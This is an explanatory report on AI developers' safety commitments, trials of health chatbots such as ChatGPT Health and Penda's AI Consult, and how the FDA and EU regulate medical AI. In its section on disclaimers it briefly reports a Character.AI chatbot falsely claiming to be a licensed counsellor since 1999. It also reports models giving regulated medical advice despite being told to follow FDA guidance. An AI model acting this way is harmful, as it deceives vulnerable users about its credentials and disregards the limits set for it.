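### Rules that take rivals into account

Since April 2025, OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to change its safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have increased the danger to the public, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it.

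Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly dropping a safeguard because a competitor has launched a product, but the clause still lets the least careful large developer affect how careful OpenAI has to be. OpenAI defended Astra's release by arguing that its safeguards were sufficient, not by invoking the clause. In August it told Axios that it was rewriting the framework.

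Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

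That argument may well be right, and race models give it some support. But the temptation to cut corners is greatest in a close race, where a company is least likely to have a significant lead. The new pledge does not apply in that situation, though the old one would have. The company also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

The clauses show that two leading developers expected rivals' behaviour to affect their safety decisions, but neither clause shows that anyone has released an inadequately tested model. They are better evidence than an anonymous complaint because the companies published them and gave their reasons.

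### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 the leading AI companies signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in August that pacing meant giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither man offered to slow down alone for long. Slowing down could lose a company customers, whereas accepting evaluators means giving up some secrecy and convenience.

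The replies were mostly hostile. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips used to train these models, dismissed warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies should manage the risks themselves. Trump called the fear that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and rejected stronger guardrails, although his administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a release and forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Other opponents argued that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

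Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies can delay models on their own when necessary, they have less need for an agreement to slow down. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 partly supports this argument.

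Those who call for coordination are in effect conceding part of the critics' case, since a company that could always take the time it needed would not have to ask its rivals to slow down too. They may also benefit, because a general slowdown could help the leaders stay ahead, and Barez warned that companies might shape the outside evaluation for their own benefit. A developer that believes only a joint slowdown will work can also use that belief as an excuse to support one in public and carry on as before. Denis Newman-Griffis, who researches AI in health at the University of Sheffield, said that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see", and wants governments to set the limits instead.

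## What trials of chatbots in health have found

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), though medical advice played no known part in the delays of 2026. Inadequate testing should be fairly easy to detect in health, because medicine has long-established ways of measuring whether advice helps people.

### From exam questions to patients' outcomes

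Researchers can test a medical chatbot in four main ways, each closer to real care than the one before:

1. **Exam questions** show whether the model knows the answer when somebody has already set out the facts.
2. **Simulated cases**, or vignettes, describe an invented patient, and doctors judge the model's advice.
3. **Trials with real users** let people describe the problem in their own words and decide what to do with the answer.
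4. **Trials in care** measure what happens to patients.

A good result at one stage of testing often doesn't carry over to the next. In a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, members of the public worked through medical scenarios with a chatbot's help. The models did far better alone than the people who used them. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial as evidence that people leave out symptoms and misapply advice even when the chatbot is right.

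Losses at each step add up. Suppose a user mentions the decisive symptom 70% of the time, the model then gives the right advice 95% of the time, and the user follows it 70% of the time. Only 47% of users would do the right thing because of the chatbot. A model that always gave the right advice in these cases would raise this only to 49%, unless it also got better at drawing out missing symptoms or persuading people to act.

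### What OpenAI tested before launching ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot. The company said in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times in two years.

OpenAI also evaluated the underlying model with HealthBench, its own benchmark, which marks a model's answers in realistic health conversations against criteria that physicians wrote. A model can lose marks for not asking about something important or not sending a patient to a doctor, so HealthBench tests more than an exam does. But it belongs on the second rung, because nobody has to act on the answers.

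The launch announcement gave no HealthBench scores and described no trial with users, though OpenAI may have had unpublished results. OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but also that physicians had shaped how urgently it tells people to see a clinician. Judging that urgency is called triage, and a mistake can be fatal even if the product doesn't claim to diagnose anything.

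OpenAI began with a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and planned to open the product to everyone "in the coming weeks". The wider launch did not come until 23 July, and it covered only adults in the United States. OpenAI said that physicians had "extensively tested" the product before this release, but again did not give the results.

OpenAI limited the health product to a restricted group for six months, longer than it had planned. This was a real staged release, but it limited access to the product more than it limited the use of ChatGPT for health questions. At the January launch, 230 million people a week were already asking ordinary ChatGPT about health. Even among early users of the health product, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT draw on connected health information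 in any conversation, with the user's permission.

OpenAI released products for hospitals much faster. OpenAI (2026) announced OpenAI for Healthcare on 8 January and said ChatGPT for Healthcare was available the same day and already rolling out to institutions such as Boston Children's Hospital and Cedars-Sinai. Hospital staff can catch some of a model's errors before they reach a patient, but a person using ChatGPT at home usually has nobody to catch them.

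### What independent testers found

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls their work the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

Researchers wrote 60 vignettes and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or sex, or by adding a friend who said the symptoms were nothing serious. ChatGPT Health, then running on a small version of GPT-5, had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each case. Three physicians had set the correct level using clinical guidelines.

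Ramaswamy and colleagues collected 960 answers between 9 and 11 January and published the results on 23 February. In cases with a single correct level, the chatbot did best with problems of middling urgency:

| Correct advice | Share of answers that gave it | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 35.2% | Too cautious |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | Either direction |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% | Either direction |
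| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | Not urgent enough |

In the last row, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the emergency in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. This does not mean that it misses half of all emergencies, because the 64 answers came from only four vignettes about two illnesses. Of the 33 mistakes, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack and five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a separate test with 128 answers, the chatbot never under-triaged a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta.

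The asthma failure is still serious. In one answer, ChatGPT Health mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that breathing is failing. It then played this down, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies but does less well when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

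They also found that a banner offering help from a suicide crisis line appeared erratically. When they described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that contained only the patient's symptoms and history, and in none that also included normal laboratory results. Normal laboratory results are not evidence that someone is safe from suicide. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and for only one of the six in which the patient had identified a method.

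OpenAI could probably have found the banner fault before launch by entering the same message with and without blood results. The Raine family had filed its lawsuit more than four months earlier, so the company had strong reason to check. This is good evidence of inadequate testing, although it doesn't show that pressure from a rival or a deadline cut the testing short.

### How the test format changes the result

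Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the format of the Mount Sinai test caused part of the failure. The chatbot had to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions, conditions people don't normally set when they talk to a chatbot.

To test whether the answer format affected the models' advice, researchers wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each of five models 25 times as a multiple-choice question and 25 times as a free-text question. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care in the multiple-choice format and always did in free text. GPT-5.2 chose the right option 4 times out of 25 but got every free-text answer right. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

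A second experiment with the original vignettes complicates this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave all 60 to six models and compared several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the models did worst when they answered freely:

| Patient's message | Required answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original structured text | One letter | 17% |
| Natural wording | One letter | 21% |
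| Natural wording | The model's own words | 50% |

All the free-form answers that counted as mistakes told the patient to see someone the same day. The scale had no level for this, so the graders placed it under "within 24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a further sign was present. In a real conversation, the user could have checked for that sign and reported back.

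The 52% figure is therefore uncertain, but so is the claim that chatbots are safer in ordinary conversation. Seeking care the same day might be soon enough for one asthma patient but too late for another. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Their objection also applies less to the crisis banner, which either appears or doesn't.

### Better decisions in Nairobi, but not clearly healthier patients

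The most informative trials in patient care tested a tool for clinicians rather than the public. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must look at a red warning but can reject its advice.

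Penda introduced the tool gradually. Its staff first audited 100 randomly chosen cases in which clinicians had used an earlier version, and found no unsafe answers. In January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the rest, the tool ran in "shadow mode", in which it recorded the warnings it would have given but showed them to no one. A developer can use shadow mode to test a product on real cases before its advice can affect a patient.

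Some faults nevertheless appeared only in real use. The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice arrived too late to be useful. Penda found this by watching clinicians at work and rewrote the software. This supports the companies' argument for learning from use, but Penda did so with about 50 trained users and a system for reporting harm to patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits from this period. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

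OpenAI paid for the study, helped analyse it and selected the physicians. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits. Its grades showed 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger benefit than the physicians' grades showed. A company that relied on the model's grades alone would have overestimated how much its product helped.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. PATH, a global health organisation, sponsored the trial. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

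Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have had a modest benefit or none.

Yet expert reviewers rated the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool as clearly better. One reason this didn't measurably improve patients' health is that about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure without the tool. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small reduction. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although independent reviewers linked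 none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool.

Clinicians also often failed to use good advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases with red warnings and judged 92% of the tool's outputs to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. So patients can miss much of a model's benefit when even trained professionals don't act on its advice.

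### What counts as success

A well-designed trial can still provide little evidence about health. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised patients at two Chinese hospitals and analysed data from 2,069 of them. Some patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot wrote the specialist a report. It ran on a model the researchers call "GPT-4.0 mini". Some of the researchers were from the technology company Tencent.

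Patients who used the chatbot on their own spent an average of 3.14 minutes with the doctor, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. They also spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors but not for patients. They rated ease of communication 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 in the other group. Shorter consultations and easier communication are useful in a crowded hospital, but the trial's main measures did not include whether patients recovered.

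Doctors rated the chatbot's reports at 3.69 out of 5 for coordinating care, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports. But the usual reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any summary of the symptoms would have done better. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, a plan for a review of such studies, warns that researchers often compare an engaging chatbot with a minimal alternative. This can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. The problem is especially serious in mental health, where attention and the expectation of improvement can themselves make people report feeling better.

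### Lawsuits and case reports

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

Lawsuits like this and doctors' case reports of single patients are signals of possible harm, but, as with news of other failures, they can't be used to work out how often harm occurs. Patients whom a chatbot persuaded to go to hospital in time have no reason to sue, and if a patient dies, the chats may go unread.

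Testers can still use a signal to decide what to test. After this lawsuit, a developer could write conversations in which a religious user describes breathlessness or chest pain, and check whether the chatbot recommends urgent care as often as it does for other users. If the pastor kept his conversation, doctors could also judge the advice he received, which is rarely possible when someone relies on a friend's advice.

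### By the time the results appear

Researchers study one version of a model, and the developer has often released another before they publish:

| Study | Model | Testing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Small version of GPT-5 | 9–11 January 2026 | 23 February 2026 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January–April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April–July 2025 | 26 June 2026 |

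The wait was six weeks for the simulated cases and more than 11 months for the randomised trial in Nairobi, so the evidence that matters most for patients is also the most out of date. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, a month after the Nairobi trial enrolled its last patient.

Developers can reasonably reply that their newer models do better. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that it asked physicians to answer health questions with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI. Other physicians then compared these answers with those of several models. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model for free users, above the physicians and older models, and found that it missed fewer warning signs.

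These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure how physicians rate the answers, not what patients do with them. OpenAI also says that the share of health answers with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but it does not give the starting rate. With a billion health answers a week, a fall from 10% to 2.9% would leave 29 million answers with a possible error each week, while a fall from 0.1% to 0.029% would leave 290,000.

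Independent evidence partly supports the developers. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, a 2023 study, used the cases of 37 emergency patients. ChatGPT gave unsafe triage advice for 41% of them with GPT-3.5 and 22% with GPT-4, a large improvement. But GPT-4 still gave unsafe advice more often than the older symptom checkers WebMD (19%) and Ada (14%), which do not use a general-purpose chatbot.

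Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested more recent chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of them describing emergencies. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the emergencies, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. ChatGPT's rate of 8% is far lower than the 52% from January, but the questions and the product were different. Because there were only 50 emergencies, its true rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

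Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations. ChatGPT's answers were clinically consistent for 94% of the questions, Gemini's for 89.3% and Grok's for 84.7%. A user who asks only once cannot know whether the chatbot would give different advice the next time.

Even in this study, the researchers could not keep up with new model releases. They ran the first round from 1 to 5 July and the second from 11 to 15 July, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public between the two rounds. By the time the researchers published their results on 4 November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra.

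### Who has to prove that a new model is safe

The Nairobi trial took 14 months from its first patient to publication. If clinics had to wait that long for a full trial of every new model, they would always be using an old one, and some patients would be worse off if the new one was better.

Newer models tend to be better, but that does not show that a particular one is safe. The developer has the model before anyone else and can pay for testing, whereas outsiders usually have to wait for the launch. If outsiders must also prove that the model is dangerous, the public will bear the risk while they collect the evidence, and the developer can then dismiss their results as out of date. This is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on whoever releases the model.

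Testing every update need not take much work. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected their answers in three days and made all their prompts available. If OpenAI has fixed the asthma failure and the crisis banner, it could show this by running the same prompts on each new model and publishing the results. Outside testers would also need to supply new cases, in case the model had been trained on the public ones. The researchers want consumer health tools to pass, at a minimum, an external test on emergencies before widespread release.

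Trials with people take longer, but some of their findings do not depend on the model. Whichever model is used, patients will probably still leave out symptoms and busy clinicians will still dismiss warnings. Developers could therefore run the quick tests on every new model and repeat the slower trials when they change how people use the product. OpenAI made such a change in July 2026, when it let ChatGPT bring medical records into everyday conversations.

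## Whether health uses should need approval before release

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through well-controlled trials in people, that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The maker of a medical device often has to show much less. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most in the lowest class need no review before sale. For a device in the middle class, the maker usually only has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, and only the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. In the European Union, the maker must evaluate the device clinically, and for most devices above the lowest risk class, a private inspection body must check the evidence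 before the maker can add the CE mark and sell it.

A product can be approved as a medical device without a clinical trial. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Of these, 24% had no clinical performance study, and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. This suggests that validation matters, although companies that validated their devices may also have been more careful in other ways.

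### One model, three products

Whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. Suppose a company sells the same model as a general assistant, as a coach for better sleep and breathing, and as a tool that tells people with asthma whether they need emergency care. A man who has been wheezing all night types the same message into each. All three tell him to see a doctor in a day or two, but he needs to go to hospital immediately.

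| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant | No FDA review | Not a medical device; the maker must tell users they are talking to an AI |
| Wellness coach | No FDA review if the risk is low and the claims avoid specific diseases | Not a medical device |
| Asthma checker | A device that needs FDA review before sale | A device that needs clinical evaluation, a CE mark and monitoring after sale; generally "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act |

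Only the maker of the asthma checker has to prove anything about asthma, although a wrong answer is equally dangerous in all three products. The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, made a similar distinction in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). It said a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device unless its developer adapts it for medicine or claims that people can use it for a medical purpose.

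*Emerging shadow health systems* (Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik, 2026) points out that makers can avoid the EU's medical device rules through disclaimers and product descriptions. This gives a company in a hurry a reason to claim less for its product. ChatGPT and ChatGPT Health run on the same underlying model, and OpenAI presents neither as a medical device. In the United States, the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

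Under the American rules, a product's functions, as well as the claims made for it, can make it a device, for example if it supports urgent medical decisions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. If the wellness coach told the wheezing man how many puffs of his inhaler to take, the FDA might object whatever the label said, but only if someone at the agency noticed.

### What authorities have done so far

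The World Health Organization (WHO) warned in May 2023 that hasty adoption of untested systems could cause errors by health workers, harm patients and erode trust in AI. It called for clear evidence of benefit before language models were widely used in routine care. In January 2024 it published guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images and other data as well as text. The WHO recommended that governments assign an agency to assess and approve such models for health care, and require independent audits after large-scale release.

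The WHO later released its own health chatbot. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) lists it among 16 health applications based on language models, none of which had approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. The chatbot provides general health information, so it may not have needed approval.

Some American states have regulated the use of AI in therapy. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI and barred licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, while Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are not human.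 The Illinois and Nevada laws mostly target products offered as therapy, so a general assistant that a depressed user confides in probably falls outside them.

The FDA's advisory committee on digital health discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. At the time, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would focus only on products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental illness, not on widely available AI tools. This left ordinary ChatGPT, the subject of the Raine family's lawsuit, largely outside the discussion.

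Several outside speakers objected to the boundary. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, argued that a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem, suitable for a wellness app, to a crisis. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, defended the existing rules, arguing that wellness products can stay low-risk under them. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that committee members stressed how easily AI can influence people and how hard it is to monitor suicidal thoughts.

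Two months later, the FDA loosened some of its rules. On 6 January 2026 it revised its guidance on wellness products and on decision-support software, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. It did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. According to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), the FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against certain prediction software, and it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January, but it had already spent two years working with physicians, so the new guidance is very unlikely to have prompted the launch.

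Decision support is exempt from device rules only if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A language model may fail this condition even when it explains itself. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that a model's explanation is more output rather than its reasoning, and that the model may cite a real paper that does not support the claim. Developers also cannot reliably keep a model exempt by instructing it. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to comply with the FDA's guidance, and both readily gave advice of the kind that would need authorisation.

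In its latest step, a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how strongly a product directs its user towards an action and how bad the consequences of an error would be. A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" might not make advice any less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Under this test, the risk in the wheezing man's case would depend on the advice he received rather than the name of the product. But the discussion paper does not settle which products count as devices, as the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

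The paper changes no rules. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. An FDA official has said that formal guidance is the goal, but Covington warns that this guidance could take months or years. As of September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that used AI, but none that used generative AI.

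### The argument for prior approval

According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots*, Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, and four colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that almost every medical use of a language model already required regulatory control in the EU and the United States. They also argued that no existing model was good enough to pass. Gilbert holds share options in Ada Health, whose symptom checker competes with chatbots, which is a reason to check his argument carefully.

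Approval before sale makes most sense when buyers cannot judge the product themselves. People can see whether a chatbot's birthday poem is any good, but those who ask it about chest pain usually do so because they don't know the answer, and a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one.

Freyer and colleagues found an example in Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with an estimated five million downloads. It used GPT-4 to play an "AI Doctor" with a cartoon portrait and a medical speciality. A tester reported chest pain, nausea and shortness of breath just after a long flight. The app suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise. These symptoms are possible signs of a blood clot in the lungs, and the physicians who reviewed the conversation said the app should have advised immediate medical attention.

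The app had opened with a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* describes a similar contradiction on Character.AI, where a chatbot claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999, while a small notice below told users to treat everything it said as fiction. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik add that repeated, personal conversations can make a chatbot seem more credible than users can verify. These examples show how a disclaimer can fail, but not how often it does. Some users may also understand the disclaimer but rely on the chatbot anyway because they have nobody else to ask.

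The blood pressure app also shows a weakness in the case for new rules, since a stricter law would not have helped the app's users unless it was enforced. Freyer and colleagues say that the app's claims already made it a medical device that needed approval. In January 2025 they found no evidence that authorities in the EU or the United States had enforced the rules against any such application.

### The argument against

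People without regular access to primary care are especially likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice, according to a survey cited in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. Their realistic alternative may be a web search or no advice at all. If a chatbot gives better advice than a search engine, each month of waiting for approval also does harm, though that harm is unlikely to be reported.

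But the same people are the least able to get a second opinion, so a chatbot's mistakes are less likely to come to light, as van Kolfschooten and Petročnik observe. "Better than nothing" is also the right comparison only for people who would otherwise have nothing, and many users have somewhere better to turn. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people have a medical emergency. Of these, 300 have no other source of advice, and only half of them would go to hospital on their own. The other 700 could call a nurse, and 90% of them would then go. Without a chatbot, 150 + 630 = 780 people get to hospital. If all 1,000 use a chatbot instead and 75% of each group go, the total is 750, because 75 more people from the first group go but 105 fewer from the second. With 500 people in each group, the chatbot would instead raise the total from 700 to 750.

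Another objection is that approval would take too long. New models already come out faster than full trials can be completed, and regulators are slow as well. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance took years longer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and drive away investment. The Chamber speaks for companies that would have to pay for the testing, but it's right that patients lose out when useful tools are delayed.

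The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can test a general model for every use. EU device law requires makers to identify and reduce the risks of their products. A thermometer maker can do this, but *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the approach fails when a product can do far more than its stated purpose. The FDA also accepts that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

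Strict rules could send people to a less tested product. OpenAI initially kept ChatGPT Health out of the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik think it probably did so because it expected trouble with regulators. People there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT the same health questions.

### Approving a use instead of a model

Most of the proposed compromises try to answer one or two of these objections. If regulators approve each medical use separately, nobody has to test a general model for everything. The maker of the asthma checker would have to show that it handles breathing problems well, but wouldn't have to test the model on tax law. According to Covington, the FDA already takes the view that a device's maker must evaluate the finished product, whoever built the model inside it. To help device makers do this, the FDA has suggested that model developers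 could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their applications.

Language models can gain approval for health uses, at least as narrow tools. Prof. Valmed, a decision-support tool that uses a ChatGPT model to search a curated database of guidelines and medical papers, gained approval in Europe in 2025 with the first CE mark for a language model.

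The general assistant remains outside these rules. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose that the EU presume software has a medical purpose if it processes clinical-grade health data and gives personalised health guidance, unless the maker can show otherwise. That would probably cover ChatGPT Health, and it might cover ordinary ChatGPT when a user has connected medical records to it. It would not help the wheezing man if he had never connected his records.

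The FDA is considering another way to handle the endless uses of a model, which is to assess it somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, who are not tested on every possible patient. The product would first undergo a broad set of tests on knowledge, safety and communication, and its maker would then confirm the results in realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options for this second step, from old patient records and shadow mode to prospective studies. The step is essential because chatbots that do well when tested alone can still do badly with real users. Freyer and colleagues had called the idea of treating language models like clinicians "highly speculative" only 19 months before the FDA's paper.

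### Agreeing on updates in advance

A predetermined change control plan addresses the objection about speed. The maker tells the regulator which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough. If a later version stays within the plan, the maker can release it without a new application. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them.

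The asthma checker's maker could promise to run each new version on 300 fresh emergency cases and release it only if it refers every patient to hospital. By the rule of three, a perfect score would give 95% confidence that the failure rate on similar cases is below about 1%. At the pace of the Mount Sinai test, collecting the answers would take about a day, so the maker could test every monthly update. The plan would also need mild cases, since a checker that referred everyone to hospital would pass the first test.

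These plans cover only limited changes that the maker can describe beforehand. Switching to a new generation of model could alter behaviour that nobody thought to list. The maker may also depend on another company's model and not know when it has changed. The FDA has asked whether contracts or technical controls could solve this. At the November meeting, Zuckerman doubted that anyone, particularly an agency short of staff, could properly evaluate systems that change constantly.

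### Releasing early and watching closely

The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for close monitoring afterwards. This would address the objections about access and delay by getting useful products to patients sooner. A pilot scheme called TEMPO already lets some companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One of them, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice. The FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to do this more widely.

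Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the committee that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later. Monitoring also requires finding out what happened to the patient. Penda's clinics in Nairobi could phone people after their visits, but if a chatbot wrongly reassures someone at home, its maker may see only the conversation and not what happened afterward. Early release with monitoring therefore suits clinics much better than consumer apps, unless the app's maker is willing to pay to follow up with a sample of users.

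### Independent trials

Under all of these arrangements, the maker still has an interest in a good result. Independent trials would remove that interest and give patients a judgment of quality that they cannot make themselves. Two speakers from MIT urged the FDA to require companies to open their mental health tools to outside researchers, who could test them with simulated patients in crisis. This would avoid exposing real patients to risk, but it would not show how they respond.

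Large trials would still be slow and expensive. Abrams wanted Congress to provide funding so that the FDA would depend less on industry. A randomised trial of a generative AI therapist is feasible, however. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee that his team had run one, and that their chatbot, Therabot, had produced strong improvements in depression and anxiety. The team had first trained models on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts, but abandoned those versions because their answers were unsafe or ineffective.

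Independent testers can also examine a general assistant without waiting for a regulator to decide whether it is a medical device. Mount Sinai's researchers needed only access to ChatGPT Health to find the faulty crisis banner, and OpenAI could have given them that access before launch.

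## What AI law and other high-risk industries require before release

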